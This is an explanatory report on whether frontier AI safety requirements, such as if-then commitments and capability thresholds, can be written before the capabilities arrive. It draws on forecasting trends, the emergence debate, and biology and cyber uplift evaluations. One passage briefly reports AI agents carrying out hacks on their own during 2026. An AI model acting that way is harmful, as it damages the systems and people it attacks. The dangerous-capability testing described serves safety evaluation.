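# Whether AI safety requirements can be set in advance of the capabilities they govern

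## What it means to set AI safety requirements in advance

An advance safety requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule written before the system it governs exists. An AI company or a legislature might write one without knowing when the system will arrive, and with only a rough idea of what it will be able to do. They start early because some protections take a long time to build and laws take a long time to pass. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the policymaker's side of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

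Most such rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company that develops them may publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Frameworks prescribe safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as blocking requests for help with a weapon, monitoring the model's actions, and protecting its weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer. Companies began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write one, publish it and comply with it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI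 Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this provision.

### One requirement, taken apart

Frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, which are promises or rules of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the idea with METR in 2023, explained it with one detailed example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

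Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon that could kill on a large scale, and very few of those want to. Karnofsky worried that a model could take the place of an expert adviser for anyone with access to it. In 2024 he thought the best models were probably not close to this. By 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards before release for that reason.

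The trigger in the example is a capability threshold: a described ability that sets off a stated response once a model has it. The model must be able to coach a malicious actor to the point where that actor has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky's footnotes pin this down somewhat. The actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance means, for instance, more than 10 percent. How much damage counts as catastrophic he left open, offering Covid-19, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a reference point. (Some laws use a simpler trigger, the compute threshold: an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, above which a legal duty applies.)

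In the example, the developer must have two safeguards in place once a model has the ability. It may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from extracting the advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Neither safeguard is enough without the other. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with a copy of the weights can undo that training. If the weights leak, even perfect refusals on the company's own service won't stop people from getting the advice from a copy.

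A developer that cannot yet meet those conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky noted that this rule probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the trigger is near, because a company that continues training may end up with a model it has promised not to keep. A halt clause is a rule that development stops at a threshold until adequate safeguards exist, or until someone has specified them.

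A company can adopt the example commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it. Karnofsky valued voluntary promises as a way to learn, but he did not expect them to stop companies racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also allowed for an escape clause, which lets a developer lower its own requirements under a stated condition, usually that competitors do not meet similar ones. Under the METR wording he quotes, the developer must first have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk, and must then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Vague wording can weaken a promise even without an escape clause. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to predict what a company will do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept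 its word.

The last part is the revision clause, which specifies who may change the requirement and how. Karnofsky's example has none, though he pointed out that the companies called their early frameworks provisional, and OpenAI marked its first one "Beta". Companies do revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the framework from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, starting in September 2023. Five date from 2026, including the latest, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July.

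### How far ahead each part can reach

A description of a harm can last a long time, probably longer than the test for it. People knew what a pandemic does long before language models existed, so a threshold that describes who could build which weapon should still make sense in ten years. Karnofsky's ideal test for such a threshold would give novices basic equipment, a model and an instruction to make and release the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use substitutes, most often sets of chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A model that fails them would probably make a poor adviser, but once a model passes, evaluators need a harder test to tell whether it would make a good one, and they may not have written that test yet.

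A drafter can specify the outcome a safeguard must achieve, such as "a determined user reliably fails," years ahead, but specifying the method is harder. When Karnofsky wrote, getting a model to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, was an open research problem with no promised date for a solution. Someone also has to judge whether the safeguard achieves the outcome. The developer may offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is acceptably safe in a given setting, but nobody can supply that evidence before the system is built.

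The instruction for what to do when a safeguard is missing needs hardly any technical foresight, since "do not deploy" means the same in any year. But its writer cannot know how long the wait will last or what the company or the country will lose by it. Making a requirement binding raises the same problem, because a company signs when the promise demands little and may have to give up a great deal to keep it later. The revision clause requires the least foresight, since its author only has to name a decision-maker and a procedure.

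METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, as they stood in December 2025, is loosely consistent with this picture. All twelve include deployment safeguards and provisions for updating the policy, but only eight set conditions for halting development. Companies seem more willing to commit to revising their policies than to halting development, as one would expect if the obstacle is what they would lose by halting. Part of the gap arises because a few frameworks, such as that of the developer Cohere, focus largely on risks in particular fields of use rather than on catastrophes.

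A rule can also specify how far ahead a company must set its requirements. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Signatories must therefore always plan one tier ahead, but they don't have to plan further.

### Growth provisions

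Drafters who cannot see far ahead can still include a growth provision, which is a clause or some spare capacity that lets somebody extend or upgrade the rule or safeguard later.

A legislature that sets a compute threshold can, in the same statute, give an agency the power to amend that threshold. The agency can then adjust it when training methods change, without the legislature having to pass a new act.

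Setting a safeguard in advance means building in capacity that the current model does not need. For example, a company's current model might tempt criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. The company can still design its security so that it can later strengthen it to withstand the intelligence service, which may be much cheaper than rebuilding. Karnofsky argued that many different threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, so protection that a company builds against one danger could well work against another that nobody has thought of yet.

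Anthropic's first policy built in a safety margin by designing tests to trigger somewhat below the capability the company was worried about. The company aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for improvements in method) and planned to test after every fourfold increase. If a model just missed the warning level at one test, its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and the model would still fall short of the real threshold. However, the margin depends on a forecast, because it protects only if capability rises with compute about as smoothly as the company assumed.

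### Two approaches

People who agree on all these parts still disagree about how much to set in advance. Supporters of long-range commitments want developers bound now to requirements for capabilities several steps away. One reason is lead time, the time from deciding to build a safeguard to having it working. If dangerous capabilities can emerge quickly and safeguards take years, a company that waits for the capability will start too late. A written requirement gives it a target to plan for. Anthropic reported, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, that its security team and several others had to greatly step up hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its next AI Safety Level, or ASL (its name for a set of safeguards matched to a level of model capability). Another reason is that people who disagree about when a dangerous model will arrive, or whether one ever will, can accept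 the same conditional promise, because a sceptic would expect it to require little more than running tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a conditional promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

Short-range planning means setting requirements only for current models and the next capability level, and revising them often. Much of the case for it comes from Karnofsky himself, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post of February 2026, he argued that a rigid commitment makes it harder for the company to do the wrong thing later if it foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it foresaw badly. In the latter case, he argued, staff work to satisfy the letter of a requirement they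 think unreasonable, the people who care most about safety lose time to compliance, and their colleagues come to resent safety rules in general.

He granted that the opposite worry has some merit, since companies may do the wrong thing under pressure and a flexible policy gives them more room to talk themselves into it. Flexibility can also hurt outsiders. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

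A requirement can be made legally binding before its specific content is set. An essay in Transformer, an AI policy publication, took this middle position during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill to make companies write if-then commitments and keep them. The essay argued for creating the legal framework immediately, because legislation might take another 24 months after a model had crossed a trigger. But it argued that putting particular commitments into law was premature while so little was known about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

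### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty predates frontier AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once those effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then firms and customers have adapted to the technology and have reasons to defend it.

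Genus and Stirling recount that Collingridge, who did not think control was hopeless, advised decision-makers to keep several options open, move in small steps, and prefer choices where mistakes show up quickly and are easy to correct. He distrusted projects with long lead times, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His advice sounds much like short-range planning, and a growth provision also makes a mistaken rule easier to correct. But the advice works best where people can survive their mistakes and learn from them, and nobody can undo the release of a biological weapon. Karnofsky similarly distinguished risks where prevention is feasible and matters most, which suit if-then commitments, from harms that build up through many small incidents, which may be better handled by noticing and reacting to them.

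Later experience has also made the dilemma less severe. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, treats knowledge and control as separate conditions and examines each across about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators know enough to act early when a new technology does harm through a familiar mechanism, as when a new industrial process emits a known pollutant. They have less knowledge to work with for nuclear power, one of Collingridge's main cases, because accidents are rare and have complex causes. But the conditions for controlling it are good, because it has relatively few sites, competent operators and several layers of protection. The article lists cases involving "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest.

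General-purpose AI appears to fit that last description, though not in every respect. A weapon built with a model's help could still be a familiar pathogen or poison, and in 2024 Karnofsky expected a relatively small number of developers to build the most capable next-generation models. The dilemma may therefore be more severe for some AI risks than for others.

Several questions determine which parts of a requirement people can specify in advance and which must wait. How far ahead can anyone predict AI capabilities, for instance from models' time horizons? A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Can people define a dangerous capability before it appears and detect it when it does? Can they write safeguards for models that do not yet exist, and should development halt until those safeguards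 are written? Should developers bind themselves before they know what their commitments will require? Does a law hold up better if it sets a number that officials can change or a duty that follows the state of the art? How well does planning one step ahead work in practice?

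## How far ahead AI capabilities can be predicted

Someone planning a safety requirement might want to predict average performance, the date of a specific ability, or the resulting harm. Average performance, meaning how well the best models do across a wide range of tests, has followed fairly regular trends since 2023, with one large break. The dates of specific abilities, such as the month in which a model first breaks into a company's network without help, have often surprised forecasters. Forecasts of harm, such as how many networks criminals will break into because models have this ability, have the least evidence behind them.

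### Average performance

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. In an earlier analysis, it found that growth had sped up in April 2024, to about 15 points a year.

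Epoch fitted the line to record-setting models up to June 2026 and then extended it. The extended line reaches 165.3 in early September, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that week, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). That is a close match, but only three months ahead. For 19 November 2026, about five months after the last model in the fit, Epoch's 90 percent prediction interval runs from 164.7 to 174.4. At the current pace, models would take about eight months to improve by that much.

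A planner relying on the older trend would have badly underestimated progress. Before September 2024, when reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared, the best score was rising by only about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to September 2026 gives about 145, which is 21 points too low, an error larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The older trend fits its own period reasonably well, but it contains no information about a training method that developers had not yet used.

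Another break may be under way. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal research and published its findings in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

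That calculation includes models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single step up with Claude Mythos. A planner outside the company may therefore be extending a trend that no longer fits the company's own data.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated the overall speed-up at a factor of about two but thought it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the pace between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the conclusion.

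METR's time horizon is the other widely used measure of general progress. METR estimates the 50 percent horizon by timing skilled people on software tasks and running models on the same tasks. The horizon has grown exponentially, but the estimated growth rate depends on the start date. In its Time Horizon 1.1 update, METR (2026) found a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. With the previous version of the test, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

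These measurements have also become less reliable at the top of the range. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats values above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. METR also has limited capacity, so it may measure a new model late or not at all. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of METR's latest update that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". Planners may therefore become less able to track the trend as they come to depend on it.

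A rule about one ability needs a forecast of that ability, because even an accurate average doesn't show how a model's abilities differ. GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September, but in Lee's breakdown it scored 170 in mathematics and only 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation and data, so they can estimate a large model's loss before training it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) argues that nobody can foresee a model's specific capabilities in the same way. It describes this combination as a problem for policy, because predictable general improvement encourages companies to build larger models, while their unpredictable capabilities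 make it hard to anticipate what will happen once people use them.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected examples of what it called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. Typically, models perform no better than chance up to a certain size and much better beyond it. The examples include multi-step reasoning and translation from a handful of samples. If dangerous abilities arrive like this, a developer could test every model it has and get no warning about the next one.

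Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the argument. Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a perfect answer about 0.1 percent of the time. At 80 percent per token it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent, 60 percent of the time. The model has improved steadily, but a graph of perfect answers stays flat and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scores with smoother ones, the jumps disappeared.

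That explanation probably does not cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three of their tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) objects to one of the smooth metrics, the Brier score, which rates the probabilities a model gives to each option in a multiple-choice question. The score can improve because the model spreads probability differently over the wrong options, even if it has learned nothing about which option is right. The paper concludes that some abilities stay at chance level until the loss falls to a tipping point, and that smooth metrics do not remove the tipping point.

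Other researchers doubt that the abilities are new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to a mixture of memory, linguistic knowledge and learning from the examples in the prompt.

Newer research has made some abilities easier to forecast. The method in *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) gives more weight to the loss on the pieces of text that matter for a given task. A curve fitted to the weighted loss of smaller models then predicts how larger models will score on that task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute, but only in controlled settings. Outside them, post-training (the further training that follows the basic text-prediction stage) brings out latent abilities, and models trained with similar amounts of compute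 score very differently. A company that keeps its training recipe fixed may therefore be able to forecast its next model's score on an existing test, but a legislator who knows only how much compute the company will use is much less able to do so.

The dispute matters less to safety planners than it might seem, because many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, British government testers use a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A model that completed each step 90 percent of the time, with no second tries, would finish the attack in about 3 percent of attempts. At 98 percent per step, it would finish in about half. Steady progress on single steps would still look like a sudden change to the network's owner. A smoother measure could give warning, but only to someone who had chosen it beforehand and knew what value would be enough for the whole attack. If Du and colleagues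 are right about tipping points, researchers may also not know where such a point is until a model has passed it.

### Dates that surprised forecasters

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the same standard harness, the software that presents the test to the model and carries out its moves. Over the same six months, the record on Epoch's index rose from 158.6 to 166, close to what 14 points a year implies, so the jump would not have stood out in the average. On the same day as the standard run, the foundation also tested Astra with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI, and the model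 scored 99.9 percent. The date on which a model is found to have an ability can therefore depend on the software around it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that runs the simulated network attacks, has had to revise its trend for AI cyber capability twice in about six months. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons for cybersecurity tasks, at an 80 percent success rate, were doubling every eight months, and the UK government publicised that figure. In February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did considerably better than either trend implied. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they are an exception or the start of a faster trend.

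AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore looked like a good summary of past models, but this check couldn't show how later models would perform. The test was also running out of difficult tasks, with only six that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, even though AISI had limited how much text the models could process.

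A forecaster who assumes that AI capabilities change only when a company announces a model can get the date of a new capability wrong. When AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, no model had completed AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower". AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Forecasters have tended to expect less progress than benchmarks later showed. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Its report *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. People close to the subject have made the same mistake. Zvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration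 at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's lowest plausible figure was at the top of that range.

Forecasts have also overestimated AI progress, though these errors are less prominent. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected date of the first "weakly general" AI system has moved later, and in July 2026 it stood at August 2028. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of real research task a model can do. Using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, he finds that task length at an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would imply. He attributes this to a selection effect, because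 benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and real work can seldom be marked that way.

Naam and Zvi both compare AI progress with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. Zvi considers reality several months ahead of the scenario, based on how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising, while Naam considers it far behind, based on the tasks that models finish at work. Both may be right by their own measures. If a forecast gives a date but no test for whether it came true, people can still disagree about it long after the date has passed.

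### From an ability to harm

The harm a model causes depends partly on things that tests of the model leave out, such as who can use it, what they want, and how well their targets are defended. In AISI's simulated attacks, the model starts with access to a small network that has no active defences. AISI says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to real, defended systems. It also reports that recent models have helped defenders become much better at finding weaknesses. This could partly offset attackers' gains, but defenders might be too slow to install the fixes.

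AI capabilities have risen rapidly, but so far recorded harm has not clearly risen with them. The number of cyber incidents appears to have stayed flat since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, judging by Epoch data that Stewart (2026) highlighted in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Four months is a short period, however, and victims can take a long time to discover or report an intrusion. A steady total can also hide a change in the kinds of incident. The Indian Express notes that AI agents carried out several widely reported hacks on their own during 2026, and each counts the same in the total as a familiar kind of break-in.

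Models with high scores can also fall short in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index. Criminals presumably run into some of the same difficulties, but this is only limited reassurance, because an attacker who can try a hundred targets may need to succeed only once, while an employer needs good work nearly every time.

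Forecasting harm therefore requires predicting both when an ability will arrive and how people will behave once it does. Even a perfect prediction of abilities would leave people's behavior uncertain.

### How the error grows

A small difference in the estimated pace of AI progress leads to a large difference in predicted capabilities within a few years. If a model's time horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, it will be *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* months. Recent estimates of METR's doubling time cluster around four months, while the average since 2019 is closer to seven. The table shows the growth each figure implies.

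| Years ahead | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Ratio between the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2.4 |
| 2 | 64 times | 10.8 times | 5.9 |
| 3 | 512 times | 35 times | 14.5 |

After one year, the two forecasts describe models that might need similar safeguards. After three years, the horizon in one forecast is more than fourteen times as long as in the other. After *t* months the ratio is 2^(3*t*/28), so it doubles about every nine months.

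An error in the starting point matters less. If today's true horizon is half the measured one, every later forecast will be double what it should be, but the error won't grow beyond that. Correcting it makes each predicted date later by one doubling time, which is four or seven months.

Someone who has to write a date into a rule needs to estimate when models will reach a given horizon, rather than what horizon they will reach by a given date. A threshold at eight times the current horizon is three doublings away. Models would reach it in 12 months at the faster pace and 21 months at the slower one, a difference of nine months. A threshold at 512 times the current horizon is nine doublings away, which would take 36 or 63 months, a difference of 27 months. The error in the date grows in proportion to the number of doublings, more slowly than the error in the horizon.

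All of this assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and AISI's experience suggests that it may not. The formula also treats each doubling as an equal step in difficulty. Fithian (2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth that METR recorded while models were passing through that range may thus be a poor guide to how fast they will progress on longer tasks. Outside that range, Fithian found the assumption close to correct.

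Planners should keep dated predictions short-range and replace them often. If they look one year ahead and re-estimate the doubling time after six months, they can correct a wrong guess while the two forecasts are still fairly close. If they instead fix a schedule for three years, they may find that models passed the threshold long before the date, or that a company spent a lot of money preparing for a capability that is still far off.

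An ability is worth describing even if the date when models will gain it is uncertain. The ARC Prize Foundation published its environments when the best model could solve almost none of them, and AISI built "Cooling Tower" before any model could complete it. In both cases, people defined success without knowing when models would achieve it, and their definitions still applied when models succeeded sooner than the trends suggested. An if-then commitment can work the same way, because a rule that takes effect "once a model can do this" doesn't depend on an estimate of the doubling time, as a rule that takes effect "from January 2028" would.

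A company whose safety rule takes effect when a model reaches a certain capability will still want a rough date for that capability, because some safeguards take a long time to prepare. The EU's code of practice also requires its signatories to make such forecasts. If the forecast is wrong, the company may start preparing too early or too late, but the condition in the rule stays the same.

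## Whether a dangerous capability can be defined and detected as planned

An if-then rule needs no date, but somebody has to recognise when a model meets the rule's condition. The case for capability thresholds rests on four premises. The first is that people can describe a dangerous ability before any model has it, and the second is that tests can show when a model has acquired it. The third is that models reach the threshold early enough for developers to put safeguards in place before anyone is hurt. The fourth is that learning a model has reached the threshold will persuade other companies and governments to act too, which matters because a careful developer cannot protect the public from a rival's model.

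Anthropic had used capability thresholds for more than two years when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It reported that the thresholds had led it to build stronger safeguards, but that they were far more ambiguous than it had expected and had done little to create agreement about the risks (Anthropic, 2026).

### Describing an ability that no model has yet

By late 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published capability thresholds, with little explanation of how they had chosen them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) tried to supply some of the missing reasoning by proposing criteria for choosing the thresholds, which he called tripwires. The capability should have a plausible route to enormous harm, meaning a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. Models should be likely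 to gain it fairly soon. The safeguards should be hard enough to need preparation, since a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as the risk looks plausible. These criteria exclude fraud, for example. A model that was very good at it might cause some early losses, but banks would probably improve their detection before the damage grew very large.

Karnofsky also wanted testers to know from each description what to test. OpenAI's framework at the time referred to "meaningfully improved assistance", and testers had to decide how much help that meant. He therefore paired his tripwires with "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run within about a year.

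| Ability | Hardest practical test |
|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert on making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Novices with the model attempt equally difficult but safe laboratory tasks |
| Raising a moderately resourced state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of the top experts of 2023 | People with some expertise attempt safe tasks that normally need top experts |
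| Raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the leading intelligence services | Cyber specialists with the model attempt difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to take part |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software vulnerabilities dramatically faster | Vulnerability researchers use the model, and testers measure how much faster they work |
| Making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective | Persuasion experts use the model to try to beat the best known cost per changed vote |
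| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research | The model attempts researchers' real tasks, and the developer watches for faster progress |

Limit evals are expensive, but developers can start with any cheaper task that a model would have to master first. A model that fails this task would very probably fail the limit eval. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory tested people in this way in the Nth Country Experiment, which challenged physicists who had just received their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

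A drafter can replace vague words such as "dramatically" with figures, either the illustrative ones Karnofsky offered in footnotes or others. A harder problem arises when an ability appears in a form the description doesn't fit, as happened with AI research.

Anthropic's earlier policy described a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. Models have not acquired a junior researcher's skills all at once, so this description was less concrete than it seemed, even though the company employs such people. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 might be close to matching entry-level staff on well-defined tasks with clear criteria for success. But none of the 16 technical staff it surveyed thought that the model was likely to become a replacement for such a colleague within three months, even with better tools. They said that it could not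 manage an ambiguous task for a week and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

Yet the same group's median estimate was that the model had raised productivity by 100 percent, even though they judged that it could not replace one junior researcher. Even if those estimates were far too high, defining the capability by a researcher's job missed that a model can speed up AI research a great deal without being able to do anyone's whole job.

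The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's 2026 policy instead describe a model that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. Karnofsky's version had already allowed for both possibilities, since it covered any AI that made progress dramatically faster than in 2022–2024, by whatever mechanism. Anthropic's wording covers a model that makes researchers faster without replacing them, but it sets a much higher bar than the work of one junior employee. An outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company that changes its wording has fixed a poor description or relaxed its requirements.

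A threshold based on the pace of research is also difficult to apply in time. In February 2026 Anthropic estimated, with low confidence, that its models had improved at a fairly steady exponential rate over the past year or so. If METR is right that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in October 2025, the acceleration had already lasted about four months when Anthropic made that estimate.

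### The zone of ambiguity

The description of the biological threshold has lasted better, perhaps because people already knew what the harm would look like, but it is hard to test whether a model has reached the threshold. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were too easy to show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

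In the *Risk Report*, high test scores do not settle whether a model has a dangerous capability. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, on which expert virologists average 22 percent. It also beat the human baseline on all four laboratory-knowledge tasks Anthropic used. On one longer task, which covers part of the process of acquiring a pathogen, it scored 0.91, above the 0.8 threshold Anthropic had set for stricter safeguards.

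Anthropic has also tested how much Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards, helps people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent, while those who also had the model scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, but the 63 percent had a margin of error of 13 points either way. Even if the 25 percent was exact, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 3, a range that includes the threshold. Every participant's plan also contained critical failures, so it is unclear what a score just above the threshold would have meant.

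Anthropic says it remains uncertain about the real danger for several reasons. It does not know how skilled an attacker would be. Experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn written instructions into a working result. The safe tasks that Anthropic uses as substitutes may also be easier or harder than the dangerous ones.

### A laboratory trial with novices

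Researchers can learn something about tacit knowledge by putting novices in a laboratory, a method that also comes closest to Karnofsky's limit eval. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind at the time. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

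Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together represent the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

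Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three tasks, as did five people without them (6.6 percent). In cell culture, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the group without them, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

Nine successes are too few to settle much. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 percent of people would succeed without models and 40 percent with them. They calculated that, at the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In an unplanned analysis, they then combined the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that models make a novice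 about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have slightly reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. A very large benefit looks unlikely, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

Several things may explain why models that outscore experts on written tests helped so little. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. Of the people with access to models, 40 percent never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

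If novices did poorly partly because they used the models badly, they could do better later with the same models, as they gain practice or as other companies build tools around them. A model might then reach a capability threshold months after its release, despite having stayed below it in every earlier test. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. However, they supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a real attacker would face obstacles their participants did not.

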